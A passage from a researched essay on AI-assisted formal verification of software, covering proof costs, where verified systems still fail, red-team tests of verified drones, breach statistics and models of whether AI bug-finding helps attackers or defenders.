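- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

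These are much closer to what users want than "it doesn't crash", but they still fall short of full correctness. The proofs cover the unmodified program, in machine code for the kind of processor in most phones. They are about 6.5 million lines long, which nobody has to read, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. An expert carefully reviewing 100 of those lines a day would need 260 working days, or roughly a year. That is a lot for one library, but the processor rules can be reused.

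Anthropic's project also included some proofs of this more demanding kind. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. Confidence in that description still came from testing. The researchers ran 1.7 million random programs in both the interpreter and real Python, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases.

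The Lean version of zlib that de Moura describes is different because it is a new program. Kim Morrison, an engineer on de Moura's team, gave the job to Claude, which had no special training in proofs. Claude wrote a clear, simple implementation in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved the theorem about decompression. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the simple one, was still in progress when de Moura wrote about it. The theorem has a 1 GB limit because Claude chose a bound big enough to finish the proof, not because compression requires one. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

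The theorem falls well short of full correctness, so confidence that the Lean version can exchange files with the original zlib comes largely from the tests. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now use "formally verified" for all these different achievements. A buyer who sees the phrase on a product should therefore ask which theorem was proved.

### A price for five widely used programs

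Nobody has published a price for verifying "critical software", partly because nobody agrees on what it includes. But a rough estimate is possible for a short list. astrangeattractor suggests five programs worth verifying. Firecracker and KVM isolate cloud customers from each other. libcurl transfers data over the internet in billions of devices, SQLite is the database in most smartphones, and zlib compresses files.

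Starting from 8 person-years for 10,000 lines, and treating each program separately, the two laws give these figures without AI:

| Program | Lines of code | Linear law (person-years) | Square law (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 40 | 200 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 44 | 242 |
| libcurl | 149,000 | 119 | 1,776 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 120 | 1,800 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 125 | 1,947 |
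| Total | 560,000 | 448 | 5,965 |

(As one big program with 560,000 lines, the same code would need about 25,000 person-years under the square law, so it helps a lot that there are five.)

If AI reduces the human labor by a factor of 100 and a person-year costs $250,000, labor costs $1.1 million under the linear law and $15 million under the square law. If proofs grow with effort as they did for seL4, they will total 11 million lines under the linear law and 149 million under the square law. If the AI uses 10,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write) for every line in the finished proof, and a million tokens cost $10, each line costs ten cents, so computing also costs $1.1 million or $15 million. The total is roughly $2 million to $30 million.

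The factor of 100 is the least certain of these assumptions. It is well below the 350 that Theorem reports for its textbook, but astrangeattractor considers 3 to 10 the most plausible range for the next few years. With a factor of 10, the total rises to between $12 million and $164 million. The token figures are also guesses. Kleppmann points out that the checker rejects every invalid proof, so failed attempts do no harm beyond their cost.

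Even the highest of these totals is small compared with the damage from a serious flaw. According to de Moura, Heartbleed, a single bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review and cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with. For all of Linux, the same assumptions with the factor of 100 give about $160 million under the linear law and $640 billion under the square law.

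The estimate leaves out several costs that don't fall just because tokens get cheaper.

### Finding out what the code is supposed to do

Most of the cheap theorems state properties that don't depend on what the program is for. "It never crashes" and "the new version behaves like the old one" apply to every program. Theorem deliberately relies on this. A person defines once what counts as a correct translation, and a tool then automatically produces a specification for each new case. Such general statements can do a lot, since memory-safety bugs account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to astrangeattractor.

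For anything more specific, somebody has to decide what the program should do. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code project, recently asked an AI to describe one of the company's software toolkits in formal logic, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call this excellent news but say it doesn't show whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells formal verification, and they find the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

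libsignal was a favourable case, because cryptographers have spent decades defining what secure messaging means. A web browser is much less favourable. It has to display billions of pages correctly, many of which break the official rules, and no one could list everything that "correctly" involves. Experts also make mistakes in specifications that are far simpler. A 2024 paper that astrangeattractor cites found ten such mistakes in real libraries, including one of Amazon's for encryption.

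Old software is even harder to verify. Banks and governments depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, and the people who wrote them have often retired or died. Proving anything about a COBOL program requires a mathematical definition of what each instruction does, and COBOL has no complete one because every vendor added its own extensions. Researchers who tried to write a definition in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of the language.

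Suppose a bank's program adds up some payments, gets 12,345 and stores the result in a field with room for four digits. Depending on the compiler and its settings, the field may then contain 2,345 or the full number. A proof about this program is worthless unless it assumes the behavior of the compiler and settings the bank uses. And if the bank has been losing the first digit for thirty years, a later program may be putting it back, so correcting the error would break that program.

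Companies are already replacing this code without waiting for proofs. De Moura notes that Amazon used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota, and he complains that nobody formally verifies AI rewrites in general. Working with the compiled program, as Anthropic and Leip's team did, might get around the missing definition, because a processor's instructions must have definite meanings. This approach would require a formal model of the mainframe. It could show that a new program does the same as the old one, but not that either does what the bank wants.

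### Programs that do several things at once

Both the Anthropic project and Leip's cover only programs with a single thread, which carry out one instruction after another. Most large programs run many threads at once, and the threads' instructions can interleave in different orders. Two threads with 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two with 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion.

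A proof can cover every possible order of steps at once by using an invariant, a statement that stays true in all of them, such as "at most one thread is changing the account balance". But someone has to find the right invariants, and for low-level kernel code, astrangeattractor says researchers don't even have a good framework for stating what they want to prove. This is why the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified, despite all the work on the original. More tokens may not help much until someone solves that conceptual problem, though AI might help solve it.

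Researchers have made more progress on protocols, the rules that separate computers follow to stay in agreement. De Moura reports that Veil, a tool built on Lean, has verified one such protocol for any number of computers. For simpler protocols, Claude can find most of the necessary invariants within minutes. But a protocol is usually a page or two of rules, and the program that carries it out can be far longer.

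### Keeping a proof up to date

Software changes constantly, and every change can break the proof. A programmer who adds a feature has to prove that the new code meets the specification, and may have to alter the specification as well. Before AI, this made verified programs slow and expensive to improve. A developer who fixed one line might have needed a specialist to spend a week repairing the proof.

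AI should make most of these repairs cheap, since it can keep trying until the checker accepts the result. But whenever the specification changes, as it does with every new feature, a person still has to read the new version and decide whether it is right. And if hackers are already exploiting a flaw, developers will release a fix rather than wait two weeks for a new proof, so users will be running unverified code for a while.

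The proof may also need updating when the program hasn't changed. Leip's theorem is tied to a particular processor, so a company that bought new servers would need a new version of the proof.

### Persuading people to use it

Verified software has existed for years, but most people have ignored it. Researchers developed miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, over about ten years, yet OpenSSL, which does the same job without a proof, is far more popular. One reason is that other programs have to call miTLS differently, so anyone switching from OpenSSL would have to rewrite their own code. Programs compiled with CompCert, a verified compiler, can run more slowly than those from ordinary compilers, because nobody has proved all the optimizations that ordinary compilers use correct. When Mozilla added verified encryption code to Firefox, the code's style was also a barrier,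 since automatically generated code can have names and layouts that other programmers find hard to work with.

In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, Hansen (2026) concludes that cheap proofs won't matter unless ordinary engineers adopt them. Hansen argues that even if AI could write every proof, engineers would have to know that verified code is possible and be comfortable enough with it to ask for it. Verified code would also have to run everywhere, from web browsers to the tiny computers inside appliances.

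This is a strong objection to programs like the Lean version of zlib, which help only the people who switch to them. It is much weaker against proofs about existing software. Signal's users didn't have to do anything when Google DeepMind proved theorems about libsignal, and the same would be true of a proof about the ordinary x86 version of SQLite. If the AI finds a bug, the developers have to accept a fix, which they do routinely.

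The operators of power stations and waterworks are harder to persuade. They can't easily switch anything off, so many delay even important security updates, and a proof doesn't remove the risk of installing a new component. An engineer who has kept the same control system running for fifteen years may reasonably worry more about a botched installation than about hackers. The plan to protect critical infrastructure with verified software depends on these people, and cheaper proofs do little to change their minds.

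### Who pays for software that everyone shares

Suppose that verifying a library would cost $6 million and save each of the 10,000 companies that use it $3,000. The work would be worth doing, because the total saving is $30 million. But no company would spend $6 million to save $3,000, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. The library's maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers, would bear most of the cost and receive hardly any of the benefit. If cheaper proofs brought the cost down to $3,000, any one of the companies could justify paying for the whole job. Until then, the money has to come from someone who cares about the total saving.

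Governments or charitable foundations could pay for verification. ARIA's £20 million for verified software is an early example of government funding. The OpenAI Foundation plans to commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient, according to astrangeattractor, though verification would be only one of many uses for the money.

AI companies are already paying for some related work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free security scans of open-source projects by the company's strongest models. Over six months, the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Formal proofs would remove part of this bottleneck because a program can check them, but maintainers would still have to read the specifications and accept the fixes, and many of them are already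 overwhelmed.

de Moura sees a conflict of interest when the same company supplies both the AI and the verification. With an open-source checker, the company can't easily fake a proof, since anybody can check it again on their own computer. It could still choose a specification that is easy to meet and sounds better than it is. The few thousand lines that say what has been proved therefore deserve an independent reader, and someone has to pay that person too.

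## How well verified systems resist attack

A proof can rule out attacks that its author never thought of. Suppose a company's server runs a program that has been proven to return the larger of two numbers. An attacker who could run their own code inside the program could make it return 0 when given 1 and 2. The proof rules out that answer, so it also rules out every way of taking control of the program, even though the specification doesn't mention hacking.

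This reasoning holds only if nothing in the trusted base is wrong. For about fifteen years, people have been testing how often attackers get in through flaws in that base.

### Six weeks to hack a helicopter

The best-known test is HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team of professional hackers attacked several vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software. Two of the vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The red team had six weeks for each round, with all the source code and documentation. *DARPA's HACMS Program* (Fisher) reports that red team members also attended the design meetings. At first they could attack only remotely, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

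Before the rebuild, the hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the hackers got into the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory problems in third-party components.

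The researchers then worked in three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked again in each:

1. They rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that prevents memory-safety bugs. They also proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The red team couldn't get in.
2. They installed seL4 on the computer that talks to the ground, and kept the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux, in a separate partition. This time the red team began with full administrator access to the camera's partition. It wrecked the camera software but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight.
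3. They simulated a treacherous maintenance worker and a camera that arrives with malware already installed. Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the helicopter was attacked in mid-air in February 2017 with a safety pilot on board, who never had to touch the controls. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that hackers at the DEF CON conference tried to hack the quadcopter four years later and also failed.

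Very little of this software had a full proof of correctness. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* counts about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines as rewritten "with formal methods". But for the code written in Ivory, that mostly means it can't make memory errors, not that it behaves correctly. seL4, the most thoroughly verified part, has about 10,000 lines. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers accepted because outsiders could reach it only through the computer running seL4. Nobody proved a theorem about the security of the whole aircraft.

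So few lines were enough because seL4 has been proved to stop any component from gaining more access than the system's policy gives it, or from changing data that the policy doesn't let it change. (Another theorem rules out reading other components' secrets, but not guessing them from how long an operation takes.) An attacker who controls the camera therefore controls nothing else, so nobody has to verify Linux.

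The first phase is weaker evidence for proofs than it looks. The original quadcopter used unencrypted communications, so checking who sent the commands would have made it much harder to hijack, with or without a proof. Nobody tested a careful rewrite without formal methods for comparison. The second phase is much better evidence because the red team attacked, from the inside, the exact boundary that the theorems describe.

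Even so, the red team was human and had only six weeks, and the rules excluded radio jamming. Cofer and colleagues also see no straightforward defence against someone who takes over an authorised user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack and presents it as a threat to the HACMS approach. In its final report, the red team cautiously called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack".

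### Where the remaining bugs are

Compilers have been tested the longest. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a compiler whose result differs from all the others is probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

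CompCert, the verified compiler, had bugs. It once treated −1 as an enormous positive number and so calculated that it was larger than 1. This error and five others like it came from the unverified stage that first interprets the C code. Two more came from the mathematical model of the processor. One kind of instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432 because the model left out the limit.

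CompCert's developer responded partly by extending the proof. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for six years of processor time and found no program that it compiled wrongly, though they found such programs for every other compiler they tested. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) later reviewed the known problems and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the processor instructions.

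Ordinary debugging can also make an unverified compiler hard to break. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, recently tested an unverified C compiler written by Claude. After 11 bug fixes, it passed about 200,000 Csmith tests in one night, though this was a far easier test than the one CompCert passed.

Servers that work together are harder to verify than compilers because they depend on networks and disks. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data synchronized across several machines (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16, none of them in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right.

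Eleven of the bugs were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, one system erased its old snapshot of the data before safely storing the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose both. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a request. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The last two bugs were in specifications.

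The newest test concerns lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that Claude wrote and proved. In April 2026, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts, a programmer gave the code to a Claude agent and asked it to find flaws. The programmer first removed the theorems and the documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code "had no bugs". Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and after 105.8 million runs it had found two bugs:

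- A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can claim to contain several exabytes of data. lean-zip believes it, tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. Nobody had verified the part that reads the headers of ZIP files.
- When a Lean program asks for memory, Lean's runtime (unverified C++ code that every Lean program relies on) adds 24 bytes for its own records. But 64-bit numbers wrap around to zero after 2^64 − 1. If the program asks for 2^64 − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserves only 23, and whatever the program reads in can spill into memory that it shouldn't touch.

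The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. This is partly because the Lean language prevents most such errors, even in programs without any theorems. The result is therefore less evidence about the value of lean-zip's main theorem, which is about getting the original data back.

In all three studies, the faults were in the trusted base or at the edges of the proof, where verified code interacts with a file, a network, a disk or a processor. This is roughly what we would expect if proofs work. Knowing where the faults are is also useful, because the edges are often small enough to test thoroughly. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the edges were a few hundred lines long, and an automated toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

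DARPA estimates that about 80% of publicly listed vulnerabilities are related to parsing, which means reading data from outside the program. A proof that leaves out the parser, as lean-zip's did, may therefore not cover the part that attackers would try first.

Zero-knowledge proofs have similar weaknesses. *Lie to Me* (2026) fed false claims to four sets of tools for making and checking such proofs, and found 13 bugs. Seven of them undermined the guarantee that a false statement will fail the check, which is about the worst kind of bug for a regulator who relies on a company's proof.

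### A correct proof of an inadequate specification

One of the two specification bugs Fonseca and colleagues found was in IronFleet, a system that lets several servers act as one. Suppose a bank uses IronFleet, and a customer's phone sends a request to withdraw £100. The bank may receive the request twice, because networks sometimes duplicate messages and the phone may resend the request if it gets no reply. The bank should recognise the duplicate and deduct the money only once.

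IronFleet recognised duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch the feature off, and the altered version still passed verification. With that version, the bank could deduct £200 for a £100 withdrawal and the proof would still be valid, because the specification allowed the servers to carry out the same request twice.

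IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that applications could remove duplicates themselves. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but a bank that knew only that IronFleet was "verified" could easily have assumed it was protected from duplicates.

Making changes like the seven-line one is also a good general way to test a specification. If someone deliberately breaks a program and the proof still succeeds, the specification must be missing something. AI could run this test thousands of times, although a person would still have to decide which of the changes matter.

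The test is especially worth running when an AI wrote the specification. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI translator that had to formalize the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5%.

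Human experts' mistakes can be just as serious. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found one in a specification at Amazon, which led the company to audit several related libraries.

### How attackers actually get in

Even a flawless proof about a program protects only against attacks on that program. The best recent figures on how breaches begin come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, whose 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Credential abuse was the first step in only 13% of breaches but played some part in 39%, according to the password-management company Passwork.

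The rise in exploited flaws makes verified code look more valuable, but Verizon's researchers blame the rise mainly on slow patching, with AI a smaller factor so far, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws found in their systems, as Sultan (2026) reports in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*.

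Proofs can prevent flaws that would otherwise need patches, but organisations that put off patches may put off verified replacements too. Proofs would probably help most in products that many organisations buy from a few suppliers. *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the major attacks of early 2026 exploited several such products, including network equipment from Cisco and management tools from Ivanti and Fortinet.

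A rough calculation gives some idea of how many breaches verified code could prevent. Out of 100 breaches, 31 begin with a software flaw. Suppose proofs would rule out 70% of those flaws, half of the victims use the verified products, and half of the blocked attackers get in another way. Proofs would then prevent 31 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5 breaches. If they rule out 90% of the flaws, every victim uses the verified products, and no blocked attacker gets in another way, they would prevent about 28.

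The average breach costs $4.99 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, so the saving is between $27 million and $139 million per 100 breaches. The ceiling of 31 comes from data, but the percentages for flaws, adoption and substitution are guesses. ARIA's estimate of a trillion pounds a year falls near the top of this range.

These figures cover ordinary breaches, most of which are not catastrophes. Someone trying to black out a country might use different methods. Averages can mislead even for ordinary criminals. Alspach cites a count that ties a single extortion group, ShinyHunters, to more than half of the year's confirmed "mega-breaches" up to the end of May. The effect of proofs on the largest breaches could therefore depend on which methods a few groups prefer.

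### What verified login and access control could add

Most breaches don't begin with a software flaw, but a well-designed system can still make many of them harder or less damaging.

| How the attacker gets in | Can a proof about the code stop it? | What a verified design could add |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Yes, if the specification covers it and the flaw isn't in the trusted base | Confine the intruder to one component |
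| Stolen password | No | Require a physical security key |
| Deception | No | Make logins useless to fake websites; require a second person's approval |
| Misconfiguration | Only if the proof covers the settings | Generate the settings from a policy and prove that they match |
| Insider | No | Limit what each person can reach |

A login program that has been proven correct still admits anyone who types the right password, including a thief. A security key is harder to misuse. It holds a secret that never leaves the device, and for each login it signs a fresh message that includes the website's address. If an employee logs in to a fake site, the signed message contains the fake site's address, so the real site rejects it. A proof could show that the server never admits anyone without a valid signature, assuming the cryptography is secure. But most of the benefit comes from the key, which companies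 can already buy. A thief can also still phone the help desk and pretend to be an employee who has lost a key.

Proofs add more with configuration. A system like the helicopter's has tens of thousands of internal objects and permissions, and one mistake could create a vulnerability. The seL4 team built a tool that generates these settings from a simple description of which components may communicate. It also produces a proof that the settings match the description, so an engineer has to check only the description.

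Isolation limits the damage from stolen passwords and insiders. Suppose a hospital receptionist has access to appointments but not to infusion pumps. If the system enforces this as seL4 does, someone with her password can read or change appointments but can't reach the pumps, whatever programs they run. This could matter a lot, because stolen credentials are involved in 39% of breaches.

The hospital still has to choose a sensible policy. If the person who set up the accounts gave everyone access to everything to save time, a verified kernel will enforce that policy as reliably as a sensible one. Some people also need dangerous powers to do their jobs. The HACMS team assumed that an authorised operator could give any order, so if that operator tells the helicopter to crash, the verified software will carry out the order.

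## Whether proofs help defenders more than attackers

An AI that finds bugs is equally useful for fixing them and exploiting them. In one month, Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser, more than in the previous 15 months combined. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a blog post from the formal verification company Galois, calls this terrifying because criminals can run similar AI and need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. Galois wants defenders to stop competing to find bugs and instead prove that whole classes of them are absent.

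### Why finding most of the flaws isn't enough

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The defender finds and fixes each flaw with probability 90%, and the attacker finds each with probability 10%, all independently. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The attacker therefore has at least one way in with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, despite finding on average only a ninth as many flaws as the defender.

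Suppose 70 of the flaws are memory-safety bugs, and a proof rules them all out. The attacker's chance falls to 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. To do as well by searching harder, the defender would have to find 97% of the original flaws instead of 90%.

The benefit depends on how good the attacker is:

| Flaws left after proofs | Attacker finds 10% | Attacker finds 50% | Attacker finds all |
|---|---|---|---|
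| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If defenders remove nine-tenths of the flaws, an attacker who finds every remaining flaw still has a 65% chance of breaking in. Proofs are therefore much more valuable when they cover all of a small component than when they cover most of a large one. The kernel that kept the hacked camera away from the helicopter's flight controls is an example of such a small component.

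The 63% also depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose half the flaws are easy to find and half are hard. The defender finds 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, while the attacker finds 19% and 1%. The averages are still 90% and 10%, but the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw the defender missed drops to 17%. An attacker who concentrates on flaws the defender's tools tend to miss does better than independence suggests. If the attacker instead finds 1% of the easy flaws and 19% of the hard ones, that chance rises to 84%.

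Nobody knows how often AI tools used by attackers and defenders would find the same flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) suggest that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favour the defender. They also cite the best analysis then available of flaws found by people, which suggested, though not conclusively, that attackers rarely find the same ones as defenders.

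An attacker may need more than one flaw, for example to get through a firewall, then a server, then the computer that runs the pumps. If each has an independent 63% chance of containing a usable flaw, the attacker has a 25% chance of getting through all three. If proofs reduce the chance of a usable flaw in one of them to 10%, the attacker's chance falls to 4%.

### What happens as both sides get better

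Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest model, each unit of effort finds one of a program's N flaws. If the attacker puts in A and the defender D, neither more than N, the attacker ends up with an average of

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

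- 10 units each: 9 flaws.
- 50 units each: 25 flaws.
- 90 units each: 9 flaws.
- 100 units each: none.

More effort spent finding flaws helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender once the defender has found most of them. The model leaves out new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say the long run would decisively favour defenders only if they could find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

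A defender who relies on searching also can't tell how many bugs remain. After fixing 423 bugs, Mozilla doesn't know whether Firefox has 50 left or 5,000. A proof shows that no bugs of a particular class remain, subject to the usual assumptions about the trusted base.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, present a less comforting model. New flaws keep appearing, defenders find each one after a random delay and then put it in a queue for patching, and attackers who are exploiting a flaw attract others. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both of these:

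1. The rate at which defenders find a flaw.
2. Their spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which they can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear.

For example, suppose each active attacker attracts 1.5 others a week and leaves after a week on average, so the growth rate is 0.5. Defenders take a week on average to find a flaw, so their discovery rate is 1. They can patch ten flaws a week and eight new ones appear, so their spare capacity is 2. The discovery rate and spare capacity are both above 0.5, so the defenders are keeping up. Then AI triples the rates at which attackers attract others and defenders find and patch flaws. The growth rate becomes 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 and the spare capacity becomes 22, but the discovery rate rises only to 3, which is below the growth rate. Although both sides got the same boost, the average is now infinite because a few flaws stay hidden long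 enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers.

This result depends on attackers staying as long as before and never losing interest in a flaw. If their interest fades quickly enough, the average stays finite. The model still helps show that proofs free up patching capacity by reducing the number of new flaws, but that they don't help anyone find the remaining flaws sooner.

Experiments give mixed results on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three AI systems the same 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws to exploit and to repair. The system using GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and the one using Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. The third, using GPT-5.3-Codex, exploited 161 and repaired 175, though that difference could be due to chance. In five other pieces of software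 with flaws that weren't public, repair scores were higher in two and attack scores were higher in three.

The most relevant result for proofs is that a repair can stop one attack and still leave the program open to another. Heldt and colleagues found this in 92 of the 524 tests in which the original attack no longer succeeded. The tests weren't independent, so the exact rate, about 18%, may not mean much. A proof that the program has no memory errors would rule out every attack that relies on such an error.

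*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which AI defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws while AI attackers broke in 28.3% of the time. But once the defenders also had to keep the system running and stop every intrusion, as real defenders must, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 other claims about its character. Lohn then considers how AI would change each of them and lists 44 effects, which are too varied to give a single answer about which side AI helps more. Lohn is more definite about proofs, arguing that if AI raises the proportion of provably secure systems, even superhuman attackers will have fewer ways in.

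### Verification tools in an attacker's hands

A failed proof can show an attacker where to look. For example, the proof for the faulty program that finds the larger of two numbers gets stuck when a ≤ b, which suggests trying the inputs 1 and 2. When Claude set out to prove that 123 open-source libraries don't crash, it sometimes had to fix bugs first. An attacker could follow the same procedure and keep the bugs secret.

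A failed proof can point attackers to a bug, but this probably helps them only a little. Proofs often fail because the prover hasn't found the right invariant, so a failure may not reveal a bug. Even when it does, the attacker still has to find a way to exploit it. Attackers also already have methods that take less effort. GPT-5.5 exploited 96% of the 209 flaws in Heldt and colleagues' study using crash reports, without trying to prove anything.

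Once a proof succeeds, the defender has a lasting guarantee, while the attacker has learned that this class of flaw isn't worth looking for. Before that point, it matters a lot who runs the tool first. Defenders usually have an advantage with private software, because attackers can't run the tool on code they don't have, but not with open-source software, which anyone can download.

Published fixes can also reveal flaws to attackers. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, cite a Google report that attackers are using AI to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they repair. If a verification project fixes a hundred bugs and publishes the fixes, it puts anyone slow to install them at greater risk for a while.

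### Installing the fix

In October 2026, a case involving PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, showed how soon a bug that seems unexploitable can be exploited. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks. An attempt to prove that PHP met a specification covering these faults would have failed whether or not anyone could exploit them.

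The details leaked before the planned announcement, and the PHP developers released patches on 21 October. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the security firm WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit the flaws the same day. Scribner (2026) says in *Black October* that governments and companies took dozens of websites offline while they installed the patches. OpenAI, whose AI helped find the flaws, said that to its knowledge AI had found them before attackers did. Whittaker concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks, so this was a narrow success.

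Other victims have had even less time. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

Organisations that hurry to patch can cause failures of their own. In November 2026 a string of outages hit large American institutions:

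- 11 November: Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. The company blamed, in part, a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
- 13 November: a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- 16 November: a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments.
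- 17 November: an internal update disrupted some of Apple's services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network that it uses for classified messages.

According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to patching that followed the PHP alert, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an unnamed source who confirmed that maintenance affecting PHP was the cause.

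Officials found no link between the outages and no sign that a cyberattack caused any of them. In ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the failures had different causes. Senator Mark Warner agrees that nothing suggests an attack, but says AI is finding so many flaws that companies and agencies feel enormous pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account. Only the NSA outage has a reported connection to flaws like those in PHP, so the November outages are weak evidence that AI bug-finding is already causing widespread disruption.

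They are better evidence that installing fixes is risky, and that risk applies to verified software too. Proofs could reduce it, partly because a verified component should need fewer emergency patches. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also calls for automated proofs that a fix introduces no new security faults and doesn't break older applications. Such proofs might persuade more organisations to install fixes promptly.

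But a proof about the patch wouldn't cover everything that can go wrong around it. According to Matishak's source, the network was working again by the second day of the NSA outage, but managers were still staggering employees' arrivals because logging in strained it so much. That strain could occur even if the patch were flawless.

### Attackers go where the proofs aren't

Between the world wars, France built the Maginot Line, fortifications along part of its eastern border. Germany invaded through Belgium, where the line didn't reach. Garfinkel and Dafoe use this example to argue that a wall along an entire border is far more than twice as good as a wall along half of it.

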